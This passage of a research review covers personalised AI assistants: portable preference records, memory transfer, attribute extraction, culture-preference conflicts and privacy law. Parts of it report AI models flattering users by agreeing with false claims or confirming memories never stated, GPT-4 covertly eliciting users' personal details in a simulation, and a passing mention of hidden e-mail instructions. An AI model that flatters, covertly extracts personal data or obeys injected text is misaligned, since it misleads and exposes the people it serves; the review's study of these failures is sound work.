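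The design is also unfinished in ways that matter to users. The workshop did not settle whether permission should apply to a subject, a purpose, a role or a single session, or how withdrawing permission should take effect in other connected tools. Its examples, such as a pupil called Alice who moves her mathematics profile from one learning app to another, are invented, and the report contains no data from people using the system.

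### Puda and me.md

*Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) starts from browsing history instead of stated preferences. A browser extension records the pages a person visits. One language model summarises each page and extracts keywords, and a second picks matching items from a fixed list of up to 810 categories. The user then decides whether an outside service gets the detailed history, the keywords or only the categories. Because the list is fixed, the categories can't contain an unexpected name or address, although a category could still be revealing if the list included illnesses or religions.

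To test this, eight people played 20 fictional residents of Japan and browsed in character. A travel planner then suggested destinations based on the data it received, and a language model scored the plans from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.28 with no data, 3.30 with basic details such as age and address, 4.20 with the most detailed categories added, and 4.32 with the full history added. Maeda and colleagues therefore report that the categories achieve 97.2 per cent of the full history's performance.

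That figure overstates the benefit of the categories, because a planner with no data achieves 53 per cent by the same calculation. The categories improve on basic details by 0.90 of a possible 1.02 points, or 88 per cent, which is still a good result for so much less information. But the scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.45 to 0.53), and the same model ran the planner and judged the results. The prototype also sent the browsing data to a cloud model to choose the categories, and the team designed the access controls but did not build them.

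Puda's categories are more useful for personalising travel suggestions than tone. They could show that Ana reads about hot springs or golf, but not that she wants to be direct with her manager, because that isn't a topic she browses. The categories are also inferred attributes, even though the user controls who sees them.

*me.md*, an experimental draft of an open protocol, takes the opposite approach, storing the record as plain text files on the user's own computer, with no server or account. A general file applies everywhere, and separate folders hold topics, projects and proposals from AI agents. An agent can read what the current task needs and propose an entry, but only the user can accept one, and a refusal stays in force. The guess about Ana's indirectness would wait in the proposals folder until she rejected it. The draft also includes rules for recording where each entry came from.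 Under the draft, knowing someone's preferences doesn't give an agent permission to act for them.

Because *me.md* is so simple, it relies on each agent, or the program that runs it, to respect the limits on access. An agent that can open the folder could read all of it. The workshop's design instead has a service that refuses access to entries outside an app's permission.

| Proposal | Form of the record | How entries get in | What exists |
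|---|---|---|---|
| Human Context Protocol | Preferences in natural language, behind a server | An assistant uses the update tool | Working prototype |
| Workshop design | Readable entries with metadata, behind access controls | Capture with the user's permission | Design and invented examples |
| Puda | Browsing history, keywords or categories | Automatic recording in the browser | Partial prototype, with a test on role-played users |
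| *me.md* | Plain text files | The user writes or accepts each one | Draft specification |

### What the main assistants let users move

Commercial assistants have far more users than any of these projects, but simpler tools. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can read and correct, and a list of sources that can appear below an answer. The summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and the sources may not include everything that shaped the answer. If Ana selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less but keeps the source. To delete the information completely, she may have to remove the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file or connected app that repeats it.

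The article describes no way to import or export memories. ChatGPT users can download their chat history, which can take up to seven days to arrive. TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude* treats retrieving the memory as a separate step, in which the user then has to paste a prompt into ChatGPT to get a summary of its stored memories.

That prompt, from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, asks the old assistant to list every memory, in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the reply into Claude. Users can also export their memories from Claude by asking it to write them out word for word. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude, which focuses on work, may not keep personal details. Claude would probably keep Ana's rule about her manager but might drop a preference about messages to her sister.

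Google has adopted the same method for Gemini, as The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* explains. Users can also upload whole chat histories of up to 5 GB. Google's help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists the feature as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. According to the same page, Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted both kinds of import in November. Meta also accepts chat files from other services, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). It also describes a new tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, for switching safely.

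These tools transfer preferences as text, which loses most of the structure of each entry. Anthropic's prompt specifies a date, if available, and the content for each memory, but not whether the user stated it or the assistant inferred it, how confident the assistant was, or when the entry should expire. An inferred entry such as "Prefers to raise mistakes indirectly" would look the same as something Ana had said. The old assistant also writes the list. The prompt tells it to confirm that nothing is missing, but models don't reliably report what influences them, as Kantharuban and colleagues found with race. Ana should therefore read the list before she pastes it.

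### Low adoption of earlier stores

Few people keep their own data, although they have been able to for years. The best-known attempt to let them do so is Solid, a project of World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee. Each person has a "pod" of data and decides which apps may use it. Stanford HAI attributes the low uptake to the difficulty of running a pod, a shortage of apps, and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language.

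Proponents reply that users no longer have to fit their preferences into a database, because a language model can read a plain sentence. An O'Reilly article argues that Solid lacked mainstream demand, and that AI agents now create it because they need personal context to be useful. The argument plausibly explains why people might want a record of their preferences, but no one has yet shown that they will keep one.

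Some of the old technical problems remain. *A consumer personal-AI built on Solid*, a post on the Solid project's forum, describes a developer's work building a personal assistant on a pod at home. Outside apps need to look up the owner's identity on the internet, but a pod on a private machine can't make it available there without extra equipment. The developer's solution works only for their own apps, which defeats much of the purpose of a portable record.

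### Lock-in

Assistants become more useful as they learn about a person, which gives companies a reason to keep that knowledge to themselves. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, describe a "context flywheel", in which better answers attract more users, whose data improves the answers further. Leaving then becomes harder. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that part of the difficulty is psychological when the assistant's record of a user includes intimate disclosures. Stanford HAI concedes that the companies best placed to build rich records also benefit most from keeping them closed. The Manifund grant application *Interoperable agent memory* lists resistance from such companies as the project's main non-technical risk.

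Proponents of portable profiles answer that other companies stand to gain. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) suggests that a profile the user brings along could let a new service avoid the cold start. Anthropic and Google both built their import tools to attract other companies' users, which supports this. Companies have less reason to help users leave, although Anthropic documents both import and export. Some users have a legal right to move their data, but Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues argue in *Data Portability Revisited* (2025) that European rules still serve providers more than individuals.

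How much lock-in matters depends on what is in the record. After only 15 choices, PReF, the system that learns from paired choices, produced answers that volunteers preferred, so Ana could probably teach a new assistant her tone in a few minutes. Three years of notes on her projects and colleagues would be much harder to replace.

Portability might also discourage platforms from maintaining users' memories. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) presents an economic model in which any number of services can use a memory at once, but keeping it up to date takes effort from both the user and the platform. In the model, portability and competition increase access to memories now but shrink the stock of them in the long run, because a platform has less to gain from maintaining a record that its rivals can also use. This result is theoretical, with no data from real platforms, and it seems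 to apply less to declared preferences, since Ana can maintain her own two sentences without much help from a platform.

### Security

A single store of everything about a person is an attractive target. Suppose ten services each hold a different tenth of Ana's data, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach in a year. There is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one part will be exposed that year. If a single store holds everything and has the same 1 per cent chance of a breach, the average amount of data exposed is the same, but a breach exposes the whole record at once. That is usually worse than ten small leaks, because a thief can link her employer, health and family.

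*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that user-controlled systems still tend to send personal data to large AI companies. It calls this transitional and expects the data to stay on people's own devices in the long term, with cloud models as a fallback. When building their prototype, Puda's designers thought many current on-device models could not summarise a long history, which is one obstacle to that shift.

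*MemTrust* (2026) proposes protecting data stored in the cloud by keeping it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to hide data even from the company operating the server. A user's software would check that the sealed part runs the expected code before sending anything, and users could move their memories to another provider without exposing readable text on the way. This would protect the store itself, but it would not help if Ana authorised a dishonest app, or if hidden instructions in an e-mail caused an honest one to request more than it needed.

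### Upkeep

Users who control their own preference records also have to maintain them. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* accepts that downloading personal data is cumbersome and that most people won't do it for an uncertain benefit, but regards this as an engineering problem that developers are already solving. Stanford HAI likewise warns that any system that relies on people deliberately adding data won't spread, and wants assistants to learn preferences from conversation, with the user's permission.

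Automatic upkeep of stored memories is improving. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that, by OpenAI's own measures, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and its long-term accuracy from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. ChatGPT is widely used, but OpenAI chose the tests, and errors are still common enough that somebody has to check the record.

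Asking users to approve every entry gives the work back to them. If an agent following *me.md* proposed five entries a day, Ana would face more than 1,800 decisions a year, and she might start accepting entries without reading them. Her profile would then record a wrong guess as confirmed by her, making it look reliable. An agent can reduce this risk by proposing fewer entries and letting unanswered proposals lapse. The profile could also distinguish entries Ana approved with one click from those she wrote herself.

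## Applying a profile, and what happens when culture and preference conflict

A stored profile is useful to Ana Tanaka only if a system can use it to give her a better answer. The system must extract attributes from her past conversations, such as "prefers short e-mails", select the ones that matter for her request, and write a response that uses them. Most tests of these steps have used invented users and language models as judges. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used real conversations and human judges instead, and found problems at every step.

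### Extracting attributes

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and the researchers treated chats from the same internet address as one user. Llama 3.3 70B listed the attributes of each user that the chats stated or implied. Three paid annotators judged whether each attribute made sense. They also judged attributes from three synthetic datasets, for a total of 1,983 attributes and 77 users. They found fault with an additional 22 per cent of the attributes when the conversations were real.

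Fifty-four per cent of the faulty attributes were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" inferred from a single translation request. Another 20 per cent had no supporting evidence in the conversation. In 16 per cent, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, it recorded five years of marketing experience for somebody who had asked for a fictional cover letter. A model could similarly turn Ana's one question about page four into "has a difficult relationship with her manager".

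To catch such errors, Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier, a small language model that checks each attribute against the conversation it came from and flags it if the evidence is too weak. The verifier caught 93 per cent of the faulty attributes, but about 41 per cent of the attributes it flagged were sound. The system sent flagged attributes back to the first model, which revised or removed them. In a small test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58 per cent to above 90 per cent.

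The acceptance rate doesn't measure how much useful information remains. Suppose the verifier checks 100 attributes, of which 42 are faulty. At the rates above, it would flag 39 of the faulty attributes and about 27 of the sound ones. Deleting everything it flagged would leave 34 attributes, 31 of them sound. The acceptance rate would be 91 per cent, but about two thirds of the profile would be gone. Revising flagged attributes instead of deleting them should keep more of them, but changing "is learning French" to "once asked for a French translation", for example, makes the attribute more accurate and much less useful.

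The annotators were also judging strangers, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Ana could quickly settle most of these doubts about her own profile by looking at it.

### Selecting what matters for the request

For the second step, the researchers paired users' attributes with 41 new questions, and asked people and five language models whether each attribute should affect the answer. Each annotator said yes for about 20 per cent of the 3,969 pairs, while the models said yes for 40 to 60 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the attributes the models selected were ones that most annotators would have left out. The team's own summary, Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, gives the example of a chatbot that suggests a computer-themed holiday because the user once mentioned being a software developer.

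In the CAPRI experiments, models often inferred a user's country but then failed to use it. Here the models were given the attributes in writing and used too many of them. In everyday use, the share of attributes that are relevant is probably below 20 per cent, because the researchers first removed user-question pairs with fewer than two promising attributes.

Choosing attributes by their similarity to the question worked even worse than asking a model. Ana's rule about formality, for example, should shape the draft even though it has no words in common with a question about a wrong total. Training on the annotators' choices helped more. Before training, only 27 per cent of the attributes selected by Qwen3-4B, a small model, were relevant by the annotators' majority vote. It even selected a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Training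 raised the figure to 61 per cent, but reduced the share of relevant attributes that the model found from 94 per cent to 67.

Errors at the first two steps compound. If 58 per cent of extracted attributes are sound and 37 per cent of selected ones are relevant (the best result for an untrained model), then about 21 per cent of the attributes that reach an answer are both sound and relevant, assuming the two kinds of error are independent.

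### Writing the response

The last test gave the models a head start, since they received only attributes that the annotators had chosen as relevant. Each model wrote a personalised answer, and the annotators compared it with a generic one on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). In 54.6 per cent of cases, they rated the personalised answer no better. That figure includes ties, and the average rating was slightly on the personalised side. Every model that judged the same answers was more generous:

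| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

One reason is that several models reward answers for mentioning the user's attributes, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", even if the rest of the answer is generic. People hardly cared whether an answer did this. Reward models trained on the human ratings did no better than the best judges in the table.

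This is a problem for anyone who measures personalisation by counting the traits that appear in an answer. *MAPLE* (Piskala, 2026) proposes a design that extracts attributes in the background and selects among them when a request arrives, much like the first two steps here. With this design, answers incorporated 75 per cent of traits, up from 45 per cent. The design is sensible, but the extra traits may not make the answers better.

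The annotators saw other people's attributes, so the 54.6 per cent figure doesn't measure how Ana would rate an answer written for her. Language Interaction Lab also warns against treating their average ratings as a universal standard, because people reasonably want different things.

### When a norm and a preference conflict

Even when a system selects the right attributes, they may conflict. A user who values honesty might ask whether to correct a colleague in public, in a country where people expect indirect feedback. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) gives this example and presents PACT, a benchmark of such conflicts.

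Each PACT scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country sets the local norm. At a dinner in India, for instance, the actor can either wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot. The norms come from two existing datasets, covering 75 and 149 countries, and GPT-4o wrote the conflicting preferences. The researchers varied the country, age and gender of both people to produce 318,720 versions. In some versions only one of them wants to depart from the norm, and in others both do. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

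Six models, most of them small, differed widely in how often they allowed the preference. Llama 3.1 8B allowed it in 34 per cent of scenarios from one dataset and 45 per cent from the other, while Mistral 7B allowed it in under 1 per cent of both. DeepSeek 7B allowed it in 24 per cent of scenarios from the first dataset and 2 per cent from the second, whereas OLMo 2 7B allowed it in 3 per cent and 21 per cent. The way a dataset presents its norms can therefore matter as much as the model. Telling the models to balance norms and preferences changed the rate by about one percentage point, except in DeepSeek, where it rose by eight.

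Larger models were no more flexible. When the actor wanted to depart from the norm and the receiver did not, they allowed the actor's preference in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Ana is in this position if her manager expects indirectness. The models still enforced the norm about three quarters of the time when both people wanted to ignore it.

On average, the reason behind a preference made little difference to whether the models allowed it. They allowed 23.5 per cent of preferences based on concerns such as health, safety or privacy, and 24.4 per cent of those based on minor convenience. The researchers sorted the reasons by keyword, so the categories are rough. Even so, a good adviser would surely give more weight to a medical diet than to a wish to eat early.

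Country had a much larger effect (7.8 per cent) than age (1 per cent) or gender (0.7 per cent). Models allowed preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings. Brazil and Canada were among the five countries where Llama most often allowed them, while Bangladesh and Pakistan were among the five where it most often enforced the norm. A woman in Dhaka with Ana's preference would therefore be more likely to be told to conform. Some of this difference may come from the scenarios, since the norms in the datasets concern different matters in different countries.

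Models also gave foreigners more freedom than locals. A system that labels Ana as Brazilian might excuse bluntness in her that it would discourage in a colleague born in Toronto, even if both were sending the same message to the same manager.

### How people decide

Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in five countries what they would do themselves in 63 of the scenarios and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how often participants chose the preference over the norm.

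| Participants' country | What I would do | What is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

People mostly followed the norm, but the gap between the columns shows that knowing a norm is different from intending to follow it. Brazilians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought others would approve of, and Americans allowed themselves less. This does not fit the usual ranking of countries by individualism, which puts the United States near the top and Brazil much lower. There were only about 40 people per country, and many of the scenarios took place abroad, so the figures are a poor guide to how Brazilians behave at home.

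The country where a scenario took place predicted people's choices best, followed by the participant's own country. Age and gender had no significant effect. People disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they knew when others there ignored the norm. A model that presents a country's norm as settled may therefore be least convincing to people who live there.

Models could often pick the majority's choice without reflecting how divided people were. If 95 per cent of people would wait for the host in one scenario and 55 per cent in another, a model that always answers "wait" matches the majority both times. To test this, Borah and colleagues had each model answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, and checked whether its answers varied most on the scenarios that divided real people. The best correlation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was only 0.24, which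 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation.

The order of the options also affected some models. When OLMo was asked what it would do, it chose the norm 42 per cent of the time if the norm came first and 88 per cent if it came second. The main benchmark randomised the order, which keeps this effect from biasing the averages, but the single answer a user gets can still depend on the order.

### Three orders of precedence

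A developer can decide in advance what takes precedence in such conflicts, rather than leave them to a model's default behaviour. Suppose Ana's profile contains her correction "State mistakes plainly", but people in her office expect staff to raise a manager's mistakes privately and indirectly. The table shows the results of three possible orders of precedence, first for the wrong total and then for a more serious case in which the report gives the wrong safety limit and Ana would rather say nothing.

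| Order | Wrong total | Wrong safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, then preference | A private message: "Could we look at page four again?" | A private hint, which the manager may miss |
| Preference, then norm | A private message: "The total on page four is incorrect." | Help with saying nothing |
| Universal limits, then preference, then norm | The same plain message, sent privately | Advice that somebody has to correct the figure, and a choice of ways to report it |

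The lower-ranked rule still applies to anything the higher-ranked one doesn't cover. Ana's rule covers wording but not the setting, so even when her preference comes first, the office norm keeps the message private. Putting the norm first overrides her explicit request because of a generalisation about her office. Putting her preference first works well for the total but badly for the safety limit, where other people could get hurt.

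Borah and colleagues acknowledge that PACT's two options make the conflict look sharper than it usually is. A chatbot can write the plain message and add that some managers would respond better if it were phrased as a question. Ana then knows about the norm and can decide whether to follow it.

Her preference should also count for more in some parts of the answer than in others. If she wants the chatbot to be blunt with her, nobody else is affected. But the message to her manager affects the manager, who didn't choose her settings and whose reaction will affect her, so the norm should count for more there.

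### Whose norms count

Ana learned one set of norms in São Paulo and works under another in Toronto. PACT would use the norms of the receiver's country, which is the better choice for this message because the manager will interpret it by the standards of the office. A norm from Ana's upbringing may explain why a plain sentence feels rude to her, but it can't predict how the manager will react.

However, "Canada" is also only a proxy for her workplace's norms. The office could belong to a Japanese company, or the manager could have moved from Germany last year. A remark from Ana about her manager, such as "she hates it when people hint", should therefore take precedence over the country's norm.

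The answer changes if Ana asks how to raise a mistake with her aunt in São Paulo, because the local norms are then Brazilian. The relevant norms depend on where the conversation takes place and who takes part in it, so a single cultural setting in her profile would be wrong for one of the two requests.

### Limits that no preference may override

The third order treats a universal limit as a boundary, not as one more consideration to weigh. If A(x) is the set of answers to request x that respect the limits, the system picks

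the answer y in A(x) with the highest r(x, y, u)

where r is the user's personal reward, for example one learned from her choices between drafts. The alternative is to add safety to the reward with a weight w. Suppose an answer that helps Ana keep quiet scores 0.9 on her preferences and 0 on safety, while one that urges her to report the error scores 0.2 and 1. The second answer wins only if w is above 0.7, and a user with a stronger wish to keep quiet could outweigh any fixed w. With a boundary, the first answer is never a candidate.

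Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argued for such limits in *Personalisation within bounds*, before the main chatbots were personalised. They argue that many of the benefits come with a matching risk. For instance, people can become dependent on a more useful assistant, and one that adapts to their values can reinforce their biases. A user's consent can't justify the harms that spread to other people, such as the polarisation that can result when everyone's assistant confirms what they already believe.

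Their framework has three tiers. National or international rules set restrictions that nobody can switch off, the company providing the model may add its own, and users can personalise the model within those limits. Ana's wish for plain wording belongs to the third tier, and a rule against helping to conceal a danger would belong to one of the first two.

The harder question is who decides which values a model follows. Kirk and colleagues describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which models meant to reflect human values instead reflect a small group of paid raters, mostly in the United States, and the instructions they received. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data. On this view, a model that hasn't been personalised already reflects the preferences of the wrong people. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues,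 2024) adds that when a few developers or researchers dictate the norms, they risk excluding or under-representing various groups.

*Position* argues that research on representing diverse values too often treats constraints as secondary, and that developers should start from non-negotiable minimum constraints, even though these rule out a great many preferences that people actually hold. It also describes a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) for all stakeholders to negotiate standards together. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a system need not support every preference, but asks researchers to report what they constrain, who defined the constraint, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. It suggests that when the stakes are high, limits may need to be justified through public participation or institutions.

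Each option has a weakness. Companies can act quickly but answer mainly to their owners and customers. National rules have more legitimacy in a democracy, but a government could use them to suppress harmless preferences. Negotiation is slow, and somebody has to decide who takes part.

Ana's case suggests keeping universal limits narrow. Few people would object to a rule that a chatbot must not help hide a danger. But a rule that employees should always contradict their managers openly would impose one workplace culture's norm on everyone.

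### Keeping to preferences over time

A system can also fail to follow a user's preferences because it forgets them or remembers old ones for too long. An early benchmark, PrefEval (2025), tested whether models follow users' preferences in synthetic conversations. Zhang and colleagues found PrefEval and two other synthetic datasets easier than real chats.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, used a more realistic test. They built 200 simulated users, each with 30 days of history, from more than a million anonymised social media actions, such as likes and skipped posts. GPT-5.5 wrote matching chats, messages and calendars. The best of eight set-ups, Claude Opus 4.8 searching the records with a coding tool, scored 53.7 per cent overall. That average includes difficult tasks that have little to do with following instructions, such as predicting which post a user will like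 next.

The set-ups did better at following direct instructions. Users could tell the AI in their feed to show more or less of a topic, and the researchers checked whether it still complied after one day, three days and a week. All eight set-ups scored between 73 and 78 out of 100. They scored between 60 and 83 for leaving out personal details when these would be unwelcome or the user had ruled them out.

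Systems had more trouble dropping expired preferences, such as an interest in cruises after the trip was over. GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated preference in 26 per cent of cases when it kept a written summary of the user and revised it as new events arrived. It did so in 51 per cent of cases with Mem0, a commercial memory product that retrieves individual facts, which can match the topic but be out of date.

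Better memory can also lead a system to overuse personal information, which Jiang and colleagues call the "over-personalization tax". They scored models on how well they left out details that were irrelevant, private or unwelcome. GPT-5.5 scored higher with the user's full history than with a summary (75.4 against 71.0), but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with the summary (69.9 against 57.0). When the record included a sensitive event such as a bereavement, Gemini revealed private information in 37 per cent of cases with the full history and 6.5 per cent with the summary. Developers therefore can't assume that a form of memory that works well for one model will work well for another.

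Language models marked most of these tasks, and human judges might have marked them differently. A 30-day test also provides little evidence about preferences that a user stated years ago.

### Agreement and flattery

A system that knows what Ana likes to hear may tell her that instead of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for over-personalisation, distinguishes three forms: accepting a user's false statement, going along with exaggerated claims about values, and confirming a memory that isn't in the record. The last would happen if Ana wrote "as I told you, my manager likes blunt e-mails" and the chatbot agreed, although she had never said so.

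Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether a user's profile makes models more likely to agree with claims they should correct or qualify. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit this inappropriate agreement, each tailored to a particular invented user, and gave them to 14 models with and without that user's profile. Placing a one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and the matching profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

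*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that explicit profiles had the strongest influence. But most questions that produced sycophancy did so with most of the profiles, and only 5.5 per cent of cases were specific to a few. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, unless the difference arose because they had tailored their messages to individual users.

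People's ratings seem to cause only a small part of models' flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether raters favour agreeable answers, and found a gap of 8.6 to 10.6 points in two older datasets but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset collected for Meta. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A dataset's instructions and choice of raters may therefore affect how much flattery a model learns from it.

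Models can also flatter users by repeating their opinions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models mirrored users' perspectives more when the context revealed more about those users. Memory profiles were also associated with more agreement, though not in every model. The paper recommends that in political discussions a model should recognise a user's views but introduce others where appropriate. These experiments measure what models write, so they can't show whether people's views become narrower after months of such answers.

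The immediate danger for Ana is that she may have misread the total on page four. If so, a chatbot that has learned she is careful and likes plain statements could help her send a confident, well-worded correction that is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that systems may need to leave a profile out when a task calls for factual correction. A chatbot could check the total without seeing Ana's profile, then use the profile only to word the message.

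## Consent, privacy and law on inferred culture

A chatbot that tries to guess Ana Tanaka's culture may also infer sensitive facts about her. Her surname suggests Japanese ethnic origin, a question about fasting during working hours could suggest her religion, and one about renewing a work permit could suggest that she is an immigrant. Many laws give such facts extra protection because people face discrimination over them. A system can infer these facts even if its developers only intended it to learn her preferences for wording e-mails.

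### Hiding a detail

Ana could try to prevent the guess by hiding her surname. In the earlier invented figures, her two names gave a 50 per cent probability that she grew up in Brazil, while her first name alone gives 13 per cent. But if she later mentions a São Paulo newspaper, and such mentions are 50 times as common among users raised in Brazil as among the others, the probability rises to 88 per cent. Removing her surname from her account name also achieves nothing if her e-mail address contains it.

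Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models can infer personal details from ordinary writing. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age and place of birth. The researchers had labelled these attributes by reading the comments themselves. GPT-4 performed best, matching 85.5 per cent of their labels. In one illustration, somebody complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

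The team then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, organisations, dates and other identifying details. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. The tool cut accuracy by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels, where the writer had stated the attribute outright, but by only 8 points on the hardest, where a reader had to infer it.

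These scores are probably higher than Kimi's on the PRISM conversations because Staab and colleagues scored the models only on attributes that a human reader could establish with reasonable certainty, and picked forums where personal details were likely to come up. GPT-4's score of 92.7 per cent for place of birth is based on only 41 of the 520 profiles. As with CAPRI, the high scores come from texts known to contain evidence. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations is closer to the Reddit case than to PRISM.

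A chatbot can also try to elicit evidence from users. In a simulation by the same team, GPT-4 was secretly instructed to find out users' location, age and sex through friendly conversation. It inferred 59 per cent of these details correctly, although the simulated users were instructed not to reveal them.

Later research suggests that users can't easily stop a model from inferring things about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people struggled to predict what a model could infer from their text, and to rewrite the text to prevent those inferences.

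### What ChatGPT recorded

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about its users. It analysed data from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their records from OpenAI under European law and donated them. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of these users.

In 96 per cent of cases, ChatGPT had created the entry without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't show that users lacked controls or that OpenAI broke its own policies, which allow ChatGPT to save details that might be useful later.

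GPT-4o classified the entries and found information about the user's mental life, most often a wish or a goal, in 52 per cent of them. It put roughly 7 per cent in the categories that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often health, and 54 per cent of participants had at least one such entry. The 7 per cent figure is rough because GPT-4o's labels for the legal categories matched those of human annotators only 74 per cent of the time. OpenAI's documentation says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

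The study also classed 28 per cent of entries as personal data. That figure is probably far too low, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Nearly everything in a user's account meets that definition, including "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after somebody asked for similar bands.

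That entry was also a guess. GPT-4o judged that users had stated or closely implied 77 per cent of the saved memories, and that another 14 per cent followed logically from what they wrote. It rated the remaining 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that it didn't have access to. At that rate, the average user with memories would have about three doubtful entries out of 32. OpenAI has since changed the memory feature, so these counts describe an older version.

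Dash and colleagues also built a tool that warns users when a message could lead to a sensitive memory and suggests an impersonal wording. It would replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a request for quitting strategies. Over 94 per cent of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive matter to the user. They still contain the topic, though, which alone can change the advice a model gives.

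### How people react to seeing inferences

Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, a tool that shows people what a language model can conclude from their ChatGPT history. It extracts facts from a user's messages, then draws conclusions that go beyond them. For example, if a user asks for help with an e-mail requesting sick leave from a manager, a model could infer the user's role, their relationship with the manager and something about their health. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States tried the tool on their own conversations. Together they rated 215 inferences, about twelve each. Each person picked half of theirs, and the other half were the ones the tool had rated most sensitive.

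On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants averaged 4.33 for feeling interested and 1.67 for feeling upset. Their average comfort with an inference was 4.0, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

Some of the discomfort came from inferences that misrepresented people. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool mistook a detail in it for a fact about them. Another objected that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request: "I only asked you one time." Participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable.

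A further 15 were accurate but unwelcome. One participant described an inference about gender identity as a violation, given the political climate. People also minded when the tool used information for a purpose they hadn't expected, such as inferring a personal interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that were both surprising and intrusive.

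Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what purpose. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 when outside apps used it to act on the user's behalf. The questions paired each recipient with only one use, so they can't show whether people distrusted the advertisers or disliked the advertising.

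A sample of 18 people is too small to show how common these reactions are. Even if they had been chosen at random, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with anything from 55 to 91 per cent of all users. Having 215 ratings doesn't help much, because ratings by the same person tend to be alike. The participants were also relatively young and very familiar with AI, and they had volunteered to upload their chats. The gap between the provider and everyone else was the largest effect in the ratings, so it is the result most likely to appear in other groups. The high average comfort is a poor guide to how people would feel about a guess at their ethnicity, particularly those with reason to fear discrimination.

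### Article 9 and indirect disclosure

European law protects some inferences regardless of how people feel about them. Suppose Ana moves from Toronto to Lisbon, where the GDPR applies. Its definition of personal data expressly includes information about a person's cultural identity, so a company needs a legal basis, such as her consent or a contract with her, for anything it keeps about her culture.

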